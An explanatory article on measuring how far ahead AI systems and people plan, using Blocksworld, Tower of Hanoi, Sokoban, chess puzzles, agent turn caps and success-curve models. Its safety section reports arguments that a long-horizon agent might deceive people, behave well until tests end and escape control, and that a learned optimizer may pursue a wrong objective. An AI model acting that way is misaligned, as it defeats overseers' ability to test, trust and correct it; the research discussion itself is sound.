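# Testing how far ahead language models and game-playing agents plan

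## Planning, lookahead and the puzzles used to test them

Planning means choosing a sequence of actions to reach a goal. A chess player plans when working out a forced checkmate, and a warehouse program plans when deciding which pallet to move first so that the others stay within reach. Lookahead is the part of planning that works out the consequences of possible moves before choosing one. Programmers have written software that does this since the 1950s, and the depth of its lookahead is often a setting that anyone can read. A trained neural network has no such setting. It computes its moves from millions or billions of learned numbers, and nobody wrote down whether it uses them to compare possible futures or only to recognize the kind of position in which a certain move tends to work.

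Researchers therefore test planning from the outside, by giving a system puzzles that need more and more moves of lookahead and recording where it starts to fail. The results are hard to interpret for two reasons. First, a system may choose good moves using a heuristic (a rule or learned pattern that picks a move from features of the current position) when the test's designers expected it to search, that is, to generate and compare alternative sequences of future moves. Second, success often falls to near zero over a small increase in puzzle size, which could happen either because the system has reached a limit on planning or because it loses track of the position halfway through a long solution.

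### A worked problem in Blocksworld

The standard teaching example is Blocksworld, which consists of toy blocks on a table. In *Blocks World*, Slaney and Thiébaux call it by far the most frequent example in planning research since the 1960s, though they concede that it has little practical significance. It is appealing because it is easy to understand. Every block sits either on the table, which has room for all of them, or on exactly one other block. A block with nothing on top of it is called clear. Each move puts one clear block on the table or on another clear block.

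A state is one complete arrangement of the blocks. An action is a legal move from one state to another. A goal is a condition that a state either meets or fails, and a plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to one that meets the goal. Poole and Mackworth (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, treat this as a graph in which states are points, actions are arrows between them, and planning is the search for a path.

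Sussman's anomaly is a planning problem with three blocks. A and B start on the table, with C on top of A, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. The problem is named after Gerald Sussman, who made it popular, though *On the complexity of blocks-world planning* (Gupta and Nau, 1992) credits Allen Brown with proposing it.

Three moves are legal at the start: C to the table, C onto B, or B onto C. Suppose a player judges each move by counting how many goal conditions hold afterwards. Only B onto C satisfies a condition, so the player makes that move, which produces a single tower of B on C on A. The only legal move is now to put B back on the table, which restores the starting state. The player then puts B on C again and repeats these two moves forever.

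Looking further ahead changes the ranking of the first moves:

| First move | Goal conditions met after it | Highest count after two moves | Highest count after three moves | Three-move sequences that begin this way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C to the table | 0 | 1 | 2 (goal) | 18 |
| C onto B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| B onto C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

These sequences form a search tree, with the starting state at the root, a branch for every legal move, and further branches from each resulting state. The number of moves available at a state is its branching factor. In this puzzle it is three at the root, six when all the blocks are on the table, and one when they are in a single tower. Of the 31 sequences of three moves, only one reaches the goal, by moving C to the table, then B onto C, then A onto B. A player that compares positions two moves ahead makes the correct first move, and it finishes the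 puzzle if it keeps looking two moves ahead, so a plan of three moves can need a lookahead of only two.

A tree with a constant branching factor b has b^n positions n moves from the root. A search that works through the tree level by level therefore needs time and memory that grow exponentially with the length of the shortest solution, as Poole and Mackworth's chapter on uninformed search explains. A program can avoid some of this work by remembering the states it has already visited, because many branches lead to the same state. The saving is limited because the number of states also grows quickly, from 13 possible arrangements of three blocks to almost 59 million of ten.

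Counting goal conditions is a crude heuristic. Poole and Mackworth's chapter on heuristic search defines the word narrowly, as a function that estimates the length of the shortest route from a state to the goal. Such estimates can mislead badly. In their delivery-robot example, one location is close to the goal in a straight line but has no path to it. Writers on language models use the word more broadly, for any shortcut that selects a move without comparing continuations. The block-counting player is heuristic in both senses, because it estimates how far it is from the goal and chooses its moves from that estimate alone.

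A better heuristic solves Sussman's anomaly with no lookahead. Gupta and Nau treat a block as finished only if everything beneath it is finished too. Whenever a clear block can go straight to its finished place, their procedure puts it there. The goal doesn't place C on another block, so C belongs on the table and goes there first. C is then finished, so B can go on C, and then A can go on B. The search found the same three moves, so an observer who saw only the moves could not tell which method had produced them.

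That procedure runs into trouble when blocks obstruct each other. Suppose A sits on C and B sits on D, and the goal is A on D and B on C. Neither A nor B can go to its final position until the other has moved, so the player must first park one of them on the table. Gupta and Nau call this a deadlock. (In Sokoban, the word means a position that can no longer be solved.) When a problem contains many overlapping deadlocks, the length of the plan depends on which blocks the player parks. In one of their examples, parking block J clears three deadlocks at once, while any other choice clears two. Yet every plan that parks J takes at least 16 moves, and the problem can be solved in 15 without parking it.

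Gupta and Nau proved that finding a shortest Blocksworld plan is NP-hard, so a fast general method for it would also give fast methods for a large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Finding a plan of any length is easy however many blocks there are, because the player can put every block on the table and rebuild the towers from the bottom up, moving no block more than twice. Slaney and Thiébaux's program for shortest plans can handle up to about 150 blocks. When plans need not be shortest, ten thousand blocks take under a second, according to the title of their 1995 report. A Blocksworld test that accepts any valid plan is therefore much easier than one that requires the shortest.

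### Tower of Hanoi, Sokoban and chess puzzles

Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and N disks of different sizes, which start in a pile on one peg with the largest at the bottom. The player moves one disk at a time, may never put a larger disk on a smaller one, and must move the whole pile to a target peg. A short recursive rule solves the puzzle by moving the N − 1 smaller disks to the spare peg, then the largest disk to the target, then the N − 1 smaller disks on top of it. The number of moves is therefore T(N) = 2T(N − 1) + 1, and since T(1) = 1, this gives T(N) = 2^N − 1. Three disks take 7 moves, ten take 1,023 and twenty take 1,048,575. No shorter plan exists, because the largest disk cannot reach the target until all the others are on the spare peg.

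Adding disks to the Tower of Hanoi makes the solution longer without making any single choice much harder. At most three moves are ever legal, and a player can solve the puzzle without recursion by alternating between two kinds of move. The first shifts the smallest disk to the next peg, always in the same direction, which depends on whether the number of disks is odd or even. The second is the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk in place. Someone who knows this rule can make a million correct moves without looking ahead. Extra disks do make state tracking harder, because the player must keep a correct record of where every disk is.

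Sokoban, a computer game first published in Japan in 1982, is harder in a different way because players often cannot undo a mistake. In Blocksworld or Hanoi, a player can always recover by making extra moves. In Sokoban, a worker walks around a walled floor and pushes boxes, one at a time, until each stands on a marked square. The worker cannot pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and four boxes in a two-by-two square can never move again. If any of these stuck boxes is not already on a marked square, the level can no longer be solved. Players call this a deadlock. They can keep moving after a deadlock and may not notice it until much later.

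*Introducing the World's Strongest Sokoban Solver* (Healey, 2026) describes a simple program that prefers whichever push leaves the most boxes on marked squares. It gets stuck for the same reason as the block-counting player, but here it cannot recover. In one level that Healey analyses, 19 of the 69 floor squares are dead, meaning that a box there can never reach a marked square. The branching factor is around 16 and can reach about 176 on very large boards. In the two collections of levels that developers use to compare Sokoban programs, the average level has 16 boxes and takes about 830 moves to solve. Only about 160 of those moves are pushes, and the rest are steps that don't move a box, so the length of a Sokoban plan depends heavily on whether one counts moves or pushes.

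*Sokoban is PSPACE-complete* (Culberson, 1997) proves that deciding whether a Sokoban level can be solved is among the hardest problems in the class PSPACE. This class contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem (as some fixed power of it), however long the computation takes. A problem in PSPACE is PSPACE-complete if every other problem in the class can be quickly translated into it. An efficient method for one such problem would therefore solve all of PSPACE efficiently, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The proof constructs Sokoban levels that imitate a computing machine with a finite tape, so that a level has a solution exactly when the machine halts and accepts its input. The worker's route lengthens with the machine's running time, which can be exponential in the length of the tape.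 The result concerns the hardest levels as boards grow, and many small levels are trivial.

Chess puzzles add an opponent, so the solver needs an answer to every reply, not just a single line of moves. Each puzzle is a position, often from a real game, in which the side to move has one clearly best continuation. This usually wins a piece or ends in checkmate, an attack on the king that the other side cannot parry. "Mate in three" means that the solver can force checkmate on the third move whatever the opponent does, though the second and third moves may depend on the opponent's replies. That is five moves in all, counting both sides. A typical middlegame position has about 35 legal moves, which makes roughly 50 million sequences of that length, though good players and programs discard nearly all of them immediately.

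In chess puzzles, whether composed or taken from games, the winning first move often looks bad until the player works out what follows. It may give away the queen, and a player who judges by counting pieces will reject it. But chess players have named common patterns over two centuries, and a strong player may recognise a queen sacrifice from earlier games without calculating it. Puzzles are harder when the mate is more moves away, and harder still when the key move is a quiet one that neither captures anything nor gives check.

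### One forward pass, written reasoning and explicit search

The meaning of a score on any of these puzzles depends on how the system produces its answers. The simplest case is a network that answers in one forward pass, a single run from input to output through a fixed number of layers. A chess network that takes a board and outputs a move works this way, and so does a language model that has to name its move immediately. The number of layers limits how many sequential steps of calculation the network can do before answering. Within that limit, it may use only heuristics, or it may do some lookahead in its internal activations without writing anything down, which researchers call latent planning.

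Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, gave a theoretical argument for when training should produce a network that searches. Suppose an environment contains N different situations, each of which needs its own way of acting, and suppose training has a budget of P units of optimization. Spending f(x) of the budget buys a network that can do x units of search for itself in whatever situation it meets. The remaining P − f(x) goes into tuning heuristics, and training has to spread it over all N situations. Each situation then benefits from

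(P − f(x)) / N + x

units in total. As N grows, the first term shrinks and the second does not, so varied environments should favour search. Tic-tac-toe lies at the other extreme, since a few simple rules already give perfect play. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, and they point to a pressure in the opposite direction: a penalty on running time favours heuristics worked out in advance. A forward pass of fixed length imposes a limit of just that sort. They also thought it plausible that an ordinary network could play chess well only by learning something like a tree search internally. That was a guess in 2019, and it is one that researchers can now check by examining game-playing networks from the inside.

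A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. It still makes one forward pass for each word or fragment of a word, but each pass can use the text written so far. The text therefore serves as working memory, and the limit set by the layers no longer applies to the answer as a whole. Such a model can search by trying a line of play, noting that it fails, and going back to try another. It can also recall the recursive rule for Tower of Hanoi and write out the moves one by one, which also looks like long, careful working but involves no search.

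We know that a program with explicit search is searching, because its programmers built the search in. One widely used method, Monte Carlo tree search, grows its tree of positions unevenly. The program follows the branches that have scored best so far, with some allowance for branches it has hardly tried, until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. It adds that position and estimates its value, either by playing on to the end or with a neural network. Then it uses the estimate to update the value of every move that led there. After repeating this, typically hundreds or thousands of times, it plays the move it has explored most. The strongest chess and Go programs that Hubinger and colleagues knew of in 2019 combined this method with learned heuristics.

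Some systems put such a search around a language model. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) introduces one called FLARE, which simulates courses of action, carries their results back to the early decisions, commits only to the next action, and replans after each step. The paper claims that explicit planning machinery of this kind is necessary for coherent behaviour over long tasks, and that step-by-step reasoning falls short even with a wider search added. A chain of thought could in principle record a tree and pass values back through it, so the claim has to rest on what models actually do when they write, which a depth test can help to establish.

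Tools also make it harder to measure how far ahead a model plans, because a model that can run code may write a search program to do the lookahead. AI agents wrote all the code for Healey's Sokoban solver in a 14-day session, and it solves more levels in both standard collections than any other published solver. The agents needed great skill to build it, but we can infer very little from its results about how many pushes ahead a model can work out unaided.

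### Why AI safety researchers want to tell search from heuristics

Safety researchers care whether a system relies on heuristics or search because the two should fail differently. Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. However a system behaves, it is not an optimizer unless it does this search. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but only its designer searched for a way to do that. Heuristics tuned to one environment may stop working in another, whereas a search can fit its plan to the new circumstances, and if its objective is slightly off, it will competently pursue the wrong thing. In their example, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, it may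 navigate skilfully to the red objects. The definition is arguably too strict, since nobody has found an explicitly stored objective in the human brain, and a network that does no search can also learn the wrong target. But it does explain why good scores alone are not enough to reassure safety researchers.

The other worry concerns how far into the future a system plans, which Poole and Mackworth call its planning horizon. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024), Cohen, Kolt and colleagues argue that an agent that plans over long horizons far better than people do would have an incentive to deceive them and escape their control, because people might otherwise withhold its reward. They doubt that tests would reveal this in a sufficiently capable agent, since it might behave well until the test ended, and they propose that governments ban developers from building such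 agents. Osogami's *Position* (2025) cites the article among researchers' warnings of existential risk, and proposes that governments regulate AI agents according to the sequences of actions they take autonomously. A rule against long-term planners requires some way to identify them, and puzzles of known depth are a natural place to start. But these puzzles measure depth in moves on a small board with fixed rules, and it is an open question how well that predicts planning over months in the real world, where nobody can list all the possible actions.

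## How required depth and a player's depth are measured

To plot success against depth, researchers need to measure how much lookahead a puzzle requires and how much a player does. They estimate the required depth from the puzzle's size, its solution, or how much work a search program does on it. They estimate the player's depth from the moves it chooses or, with some language models, from the text the model writes before choosing.

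### Size, plan length and search effort

The simplest measure of a puzzle is its size, meaning the number of disks, blocks or boxes. Another is the length of the shortest plan, which usually takes only a little calculation. A third is the number of positions a standard search program expands, meaning those from which it works out every legal move. The table gives these measures for Sussman's anomaly and for Tower of Hanoi with ten disks, along with the lookahead that two kinds of player would need.

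| | Sussman's anomaly | Tower of Hanoi, ten disks |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzle size | 3 blocks | 10 disks |
| Shortest plan | 3 moves | 1,023 moves |
| Positions closer to the start than the goal is | 9 | 58,025 |
| Lookahead needed by a player that counts goal conditions | 2 moves | 512 moves |
| Lookahead needed by a player that knows a suitable rule | 0 | 0 |

In the Hanoi column, a disk meets its goal condition only when it rests on the target peg with every larger disk beneath it. The largest disk cannot get there before move 512, so a player that counts such disks gives every shorter sequence a score of zero. But a player that follows the alternating rule needs no lookahead, so the length of a plan is a poor measure of how far ahead a player must look.

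The number of positions expanded depends on the program as much as on the puzzle. A search that works level by level must reach all 58,025 positions closer to the start before it reaches the goal. A program whose heuristic gave the exact distance remaining would expand 1,023, one for each move of the solution.

The last two rows of the table show that how far ahead a player must look depends on how it scores the positions where its lookahead stops. This complicates every measure of required depth, because a puzzle has a required depth only for a specified kind of player.

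*Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues, 2025) uses a planner to define required depth. Participants traced a path through a grid on a phone, collecting every "gem" without crossing the same point twice. The planner lists all the legal paths to the next n gems, takes the shortest (choosing at random between ties) and repeats from there. It cannot backtrack. A problem's required depth is the smallest n, from 1 to 8, at which the planner has any chance of solving it. At depth 1, the planner always goes to the nearest gem, which leads to a dead end in many grids.

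This definition let them vary depth and size separately, using shallow and deep problems on each of three grid sizes. People's success fell as grids grew and as required depth rose. But on problems of depth 1, success stayed about level across the three sizes, so a test that varied size alone could have failed to show what made the other problems hard. The scale counts gems, which may be several steps apart. A planner of depth 6 can fail on a problem that a planner of depth 5 solves, because the shortest path to six gems may start in a different direction. Other researchers build graph puzzles whose construction fixes the required depth.

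### Labelling chess puzzles with an engine

A strong chess program, or engine, can be used to label a chess puzzle with its required depth. The engine searches one ply ahead (a ply is a single move by one side), then two, then three, and reports its top-ranked move after each round. The label is the shallowest depth at which that move is the puzzle's solution. A careful labeller also checks that the solution stays on top at greater depths, because engines sometimes rank it first, drop it a round later and then return to it.

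Such labels sort puzzles roughly by difficulty, but the lines an engine searches can be longer or shorter than the number on the label. Suppose White's queen can take a pawn that a bishop defends. A program that searched exactly one ply and counted pieces would count an extra pawn and make the capture, losing its queen to the bishop. Engines avoid this blunder with a quiescence search, which continues past the nominal depth through captures, and in some programs checks, until the position is quiet enough to score. A "depth 1" search therefore includes the bishop's recapture, and it may go several plies further in a long exchange of pieces. Engines also cut unpromising lines short and extend forcing ones, so a search of nominal depth 20 contains lines much shorter and much longer than 20 plies.

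An engine's scoring can add more lookahead that the depth label doesn't count. Stockfish, a widely used engine, scores positions with a small neural network, and its developers trained versions of that network on the results of deeper searches. Even a one-ply search with such a network benefits from lookahead done during training. An engine can also pick the right move for the wrong reason. If the solution happens to put a knight on a good square, the puzzle may get a label of 1 even though it takes nine plies to show that the move wins. A plot of a model's accuracy against these labels therefore shows how accuracy changes with a puzzle's difficulty for one version of one program.

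A trained network may need to look ahead much less than a piece-counter to find the same move. Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models*, trained an image generator to mark the best move on a picture of the board. In one puzzle, White's queen can take an undefended rook, but the solution is to sacrifice the queen. It gives check on f7 and then on f8, where a black rook captures it, and White's rook delivers mate on the fifth ply. The network marked the first queen move without generating any later position. It found the best move in 46.3% of test puzzles with sacrifices, against 16.4% for copying the move from the most similar training position. The network refines each picture over 20 rounds, so it could be doing some latent planning. Either way, the label "five plies" describes the depth a piece-counter would need, which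 may not be the depth this network needs.

### Capping an agent's turns

A newer measure comes from tasks in which an AI agent operates a computer by typing commands. In each turn the agent sends a batch of commands and then reads the output. Developers of these tasks often report length as the number of turns a model took, but that partly reflects the model's habits, since one model may spread over ten turns what another sends as a single script. Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, separate a task's work, the number of operations it needs, from its depth, the number of turns that have to happen in sequence because the agent can choose the next commands only after reading the last output. They define depth as

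D* = min over π of max over e of n(π, e)

Here π is a strategy for choosing commands, e is a possible starting state of the computer, and n(π, e) is the number of turns the strategy needs from that state. The possible starting states are those the agent cannot tell apart before it acts, and they may differ in software versions or file contents. D* is thus the number of turns the best strategy needs in the worst case.

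Nobody can try every strategy, so Huang and colleagues estimate D* by experiment. They tell an agent that it has at most T turns, stop it after turn T and check whether it has completed the task. The estimate is the smallest cap under which any tested model passes:

D = min {T : some model in M passes within T turns}, with T = 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80

The set M contained two inexpensive models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, with up to two runs each per cap. The method works only if the models merge their commands when told to, so the researchers tested this on artificial tasks. Some tasks had ten independent steps, and others had ten steps that each used the previous answer but were all readable from the start, so one script could complete them all. Both models passed every run of both kinds of task under a cap of three turns. The older DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed none because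 it kept working through the steps one or two turns at a time. In a control task, each answer was the key that decrypted the next instruction, and no model passed a six-step version within three turns.

They then sampled 734 tasks from six existing collections. Of the 296 software-generated tasks that were solved, 94% had a depth of 3 or less. In two of the collections, nearly nine in ten solved tasks had a depth of 1, meaning a model could send every command at once without reading any output. One of these collections, TMax, was advertised as averaging 16.3 turns.

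On 105 solved tasks that people had written or reviewed, other models also did worse as depth rose, with a rank correlation of −0.31 after controlling for the amount of work. The number of turns taken without a cap had no relation to their success after controlling for depth. The researchers also built 105 deeper tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 54 of them, and 44 of those had a depth of at least 40. The best of six models passed 47% of the tasks it attempted.

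D can be too high or too low. It is too high if the tested models merge commands badly or fail by bad luck, and adding the second model lowered the estimate on 40 of the 160 existing tasks where it ran. It is too low if a model guesses correctly about the one starting state it faces. Bad luck does not seem to explain the link with difficulty, which grew stronger (−0.43) on tasks that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had passed in both uncapped runs. The caps are coarse, so an estimate of 40 can mean anything from 21 to 40 turns. Models also use some turns to wait for slow commands or read long outputs. The most serious gap is the lack of an estimate for 333 of the 734 tasks, which the model never solved and which may well include the deepest.

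Turn depth also differs from lookahead because it counts the points at which an agent must stop planning for lack of information. Tower of Hanoi with twenty disks would probably have a turn depth of 1, since one short script can make every move. A tight cap on turns can even increase the planning an agent has to do. On tasks of depth 1, models wrote about twice as much text under a cap of one turn as without one, while issuing roughly the same number of commands. Huang and colleagues interpret this as the models reasoning about the computer instead of inspecting it.

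### Inferring people's depth from their moves

A person's lookahead leaves few outward signs apart from the moves they make. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) estimated each player's lookahead from their moves. They wrote a search program with adjustable settings, found the settings that best reproduced each person's choices, and measured how deep the fitted program searched.

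Their game was four-in-a-row, in which two players take turns to put a piece on any empty square of a 4-by-9 board. It has about 1.2 × 10^16 unfinished positions, enough to reward deep planning, and few people have practised it. The program scores a position s as

V(s) = w₀·centre(s) + c_B Σ wᵢ fᵢ(s, black) − c_W Σ wᵢ fᵢ(s, white) + noise

The centre term measures whose pieces are closer to the middle. Each fᵢ is 1 if a particular pattern is present at a particular place and 0 otherwise. The patterns are two adjacent pieces, two separated pieces, three in a row and four in a row, and each type has its own weight w. The factors c_B and c_W let a pattern's value depend on whether its owner moves next, because a player with three in a row can win immediately on their turn.

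The search builds a tree in repeated rounds:

1. From the position it has selected, the program adds every legal move, scores the results and discards any that fall too far below the best.
2. It passes the new scores back towards the current board, assuming that each side picks its own best move (the minimax rule).
3. It follows the best moves for both sides to the end of the tree, and expands that position next. This line of best play is called the principal variation.
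4. After each round it stops with a fixed probability.

To reproduce human mistakes, the program also ignores some patterns at random before each move, and occasionally plays a random move. It has ten settings: five weights, the factor for the side to move, the threshold for discarding moves, and the probabilities of stopping, ignoring a pattern and moving at random. No formula gives the probability that the program makes a particular move, so the researchers estimated it by running the program many times and comparing its moves with the person's.

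Planning depth here means the length of the principal variation, averaged over ten runs on each of 5,482 positions from human games. The positions are the same for every player, so the measured depth depends only on the settings fitted to that player, mainly the probability of stopping. If a player's depth is six plies, the program that best imitates that player finishes, on average, with a line six plies long.

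Most people had a measured depth of between four and six plies. Thirty volunteers who played five sessions gained about a quarter of a ply per session. Their playing strength rose by 90 points on the Elo scale, the rating system used in chess. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking fewer patterns. The weights did not improve. Among 1,000 users of a phone app who had each played at least 100 games, depth also rose and oversights fell, but the weights improved too.

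The program predicted 40.8% of the moves that the researchers had held back from the fitting, on a board with up to 36 empty squares. It also predicted which positions people would think about for longest, and the squares its search visited resembled those that people looked at, with some branches reaching seven moves deep. Observers who watched clips of human and program games told them apart only 55.4% of the time. Removing the tree search made the predictions worse. The link between depth and playing strength held in all 22 versions of the program in which depth could vary. The researchers also gave people 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move, and fitted depth rose with the time allowed, as it should if depth measures thinking. But the extra time did not make people play better. In the fits, they also overlooked more patterns, which cancelled the gain from greater depth.

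The evidence that depth rises with skill is therefore strong, but the figure of four to six is much less certain. It is higher than people's own reports and some earlier estimates. The program's noise adds up along each line, so its later moves are only loosely planned, and its random stopping rule often continues the search after the choice has settled. The same method gives lower depths with a rule that stops once the decision is unlikely to change, but researchers cannot determine the right stopping threshold from people's moves. Estimates for chess also vary. Eluchans and colleagues cite studies that put top players' average depth at 3.6 to 5.4 moves, and another that puts grandmasters' at 13.8.

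Skill in this game may still rest on pattern recognition. *Searching for answers* (2023), a commentary in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, places the study in an old debate over whether expertise comes mostly from recognizing patterns or from looking ahead. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest a way to combine the two: someone who takes in patterns faster can score more positions in the same time, and so search deeper. Experienced players were better at rebuilding positions from memory, especially the patterns that the program uses for scoring. In one example, 84% of experienced players restored a three-in-a-row correctly, compared with 42% of novices.

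People also adjust their depth to the problem. In the gem puzzles, Eluchans and colleagues compared each person's path before the first backtrack with the paths of all eight planners. For every required depth from 1 to 8, the planner that matched best was the shallowest one able to solve the problem. But part of this match is guaranteed, because solving a problem without backtracking rules out every shallower planner, whatever method the person used.

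### People playing a game for the first time

Van Opheusden and colleagues measured people who had played many rounds of one game. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied over 1,000 people and 121 games, nearly all of them new to the participants. The games were variations on tic-tac-toe with different boards and rules, including one where completing a line loses. Their "Intuitive Gamer" program scores each legal move by how far it extends the player's own line, how far it blocks the opponent's and how central it is, without considering later moves. Their "Expert Gamer", modelled on the four-in-a-row work, searches about five moves deep and scores positions in a more sophisticated way.

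In one experiment, 302 people played several games against each other, each game once, and made 9,892 moves. The one-step program assigned the moves they chose a probability about 1.7 times as high, on geometric average, as the deeper program did. It fit their moves best in 37 of 41 games. The exceptions included tic-tac-toe, which people already knew, and some games with unusual rules.

The two programs differ in scoring as well as depth, so this comparison alone doesn't show how far ahead novices look. A preprint version, *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025), tests depth more directly by making the one-step program look three moves ahead. The three-move version fitted people only slightly worse than the one-step version, and the difference largely disappeared near the end of games, when fewer moves remain. Novices look less far ahead than practised players,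 but "one step" is probably too exact an estimate of their depth.

Collins and colleagues also had 238 people judge how a game was likely to end before anyone had played it. The model that best matched their judgments simulated about six complete games, with both sides choosing every move by one-step scoring. People may therefore imagine a whole game while comparing alternatives only one move ahead, so a long imagined sequence doesn't prove deep search.

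### Language models that write out their search

Some language models produce text that names the moves they are considering, which is evidence that people's moves don't provide. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, used this text to reverse the four-in-a-row method, taking the search tree from the text and testing how the chosen move depended on it. Of the 27 models in their tournament, 14 made their full reasoning available, which gave 9,696 pieces of text. GPT-5 converted each into a tree, and on 140 examples that a person had also converted, it got the maximum depth right 98.6% of the time.

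The trees were shallow, with an average maximum depth of 1.00 to 3.48 plies depending on the model. Models that considered more first moves won more often. After accounting for this breadth, depth did not help predict wins, but the two measures rise together and are hard to separate with only fourteen models.

Chen and colleagues then tested whether the deeper parts of the trees affected the choice. They gave every position a pattern score h(s), much like van Opheusden's, and combined the scores by the rule

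V(s) = (1 − γ)·h(s) + γ·max V(s′)

where s′ stands for the positions that follow s in the tree. On the opponent's turn, the minimum replaces the maximum. A position with nothing after it in the tree simply keeps its score h(s). With γ = 1, only the ends of the tree count, as in ordinary minimax search. With γ = 0, the player judges each first move by the position it immediately produces. The best-fitting γ was close to zero for all 13 models with enough data. Where the two extremes predicted different moves, the shallow rule alone was right on 1,236 turns and the full search alone on 512. When the researchers generated artificial moves from each rule and fitted them again, they recovered the correct rule for 12 of the 13 models. A broader set of patterns gave a less uniform result, with γ at zero for ten models and between 0.21 and 0.44 for the other three.

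They also edited the reasoning of three models and had each model choose again. Cutting the final decision and everything about the chosen move changed the choice in 32% to 60% of cases. When they put back only the paragraphs that mentioned no move beyond the first, the choice changed in less than 5% of cases. Restoring deeper analysis reduced this rate by at most two percentage points.

This is good evidence that written lookahead can have little effect on the move, but lookahead could still influence the move through a stated conclusion. A model might analyse a line five plies deep and then write "so this move is strong" in a paragraph that names only the first move. The edit would put that paragraph back, including the result of the deep analysis. The "shallow" rule also contains some hidden lookahead, as a chess engine's depth 1 does, because a score that penalizes an opponent's open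 three in a row already accounts for the reply that would win the game.

Comparing these depths with the human figure of four to six is even riskier, and Chen and colleagues advise caution. The models' depths come from moves named in a text, which omits any latent planning, while the human figure comes from the settings of a fitted program. Chen and colleagues tested only four-in-a-row, and all the models they analysed date from 2025 or earlier.

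## What a success curve can and cannot reveal

A success curve shows the share of puzzles a system solves at each plan length, required depth or puzzle size. The curve falls when the system reaches the limit of its search, knows the right plan but makes mistakes carrying it out, has memorized only small puzzles, or runs out of room to write its answer. Calculating the curve for each case shows how much the curves overlap.

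### Slips at a constant rate

Consider a system that knows the plan and only has to write it down. Suppose it gets each move right with probability q, whatever happened before, and one wrong move ruins the attempt. It then completes a plan of n moves with probability

S(n) = q^n

The table applies this to Tower of Hanoi.

| Disks | Moves | Success at q = 0.99 | Success at q = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
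| 3 | 7 | 93% | 99% |
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% | 94% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 0% | 2% |

Either column falls smoothly when plotted against moves, with the steepest drop at the very start, but when plotted against disks it looks nearly flat until a sharp drop at the end. Each extra disk turns n moves into 2n + 1, and q^(2n+1) = q · (q^n)², so it roughly squares the success rate. Squaring hardly changes a number close to 1 but quickly shrinks a smaller one, which is why 53% becomes 28% and then 8%.

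The cliff is equally steep for every q. Success falls from 90% to 10% when the number of moves grows by a factor of ln 0.1 / ln 0.9, or about 22, which takes about 4.5 more disks. Cutting the error rate to a tenth moves the cliff about 3.3 disks to the right without changing its shape. The steepness does depend on the puzzle. In Checkers Jumping, two rows of n pieces swap places along a line by sliding and jumping, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. The same fall there requires n + 1 to grow almost fivefold, so a system with the same error rate per move would appear to decline gradually.

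Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to get the plan length at which success drops to a chosen level s:

H = ln s / ln q

For s = 50%, the longest manageable task is 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 steps at 99.9%. Raising per-step accuracy by less than one percentage point therefore makes that task ten times longer.

Some measured curves follow this law. *seqBench* (2025), which tests models on puzzles with adjustable solution length L, fitted their success rates with exp(−L/L₀). The constant L₀ ranged from 1.6 steps for Llama-3.2-3B to 85.7 for Gemini-2.5-Flash. If the error rate is the same at every step, those values correspond to per-step accuracies of about 54% and 98.8%.

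### A fixed search budget

Now take a program that makes no slips but can afford to examine only B positions. With a constant branching factor b, setting b^d equal to B gives a reachable depth of about

d ≈ log B / log b

With b = 3 and B = 10,000, this gives 8.4 moves. The complete tree down to depth eight contains 9,841 positions, counting the root, so the program can examine only 159 of the 19,683 positions at depth nine. If each puzzle has a single goal position placed at random on its level, the program solves every puzzle of depth eight or less and under 1% of those of depth nine.

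To search one move (one ply) deeper, a program must multiply its budget by b, the number of legal moves in each position. With three legal moves, doubling a budget of 10,000 positions adds only log 2 / log 3, or about 0.6 of a ply, and the program then covers roughly half of the ninth level. With about 35 legal moves, as in chess, the same budget of 10,000 reaches about 2.6 plies, and doubling it adds a fifth of a ply.

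Search therefore predicts a sharper drop in success than constant slips do, at least when the horizontal axis is required depth. In real puzzles the drop would be more gradual, because the branching factor b is not constant. *Physical Complexity of a Cognitive Artifact* (2025) plots its average over the course of solving several puzzles. It declines steadily in three puzzles about fitting pieces into a shape, but rises and falls in chess. Puzzles of equal depth then require different amounts of search, so search fails at a shallower depth on some than on others. A good heuristic also lets a program skip many branches, which lowers the effective b and moves the drop by an amount nobody can calculate from the rules alone.

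### Memory, partial heuristics and output limits

A system that has only memorized solutions can also produce a cliff. Suppose it has stored the right move for 40,000 Blocksworld arrangements, starting with the smallest puzzles, with one fixed goal for each size. Even if all 40,000 were for a single size, they could cover all 37,633 arrangements of seven blocks, but only about 10% of those of eight and less than 1% of those of nine. A standard Tower of Hanoi test has just one starting position per size, so a memorizer would score 100% up to the largest puzzle whose solution it had stored, and zero after that.

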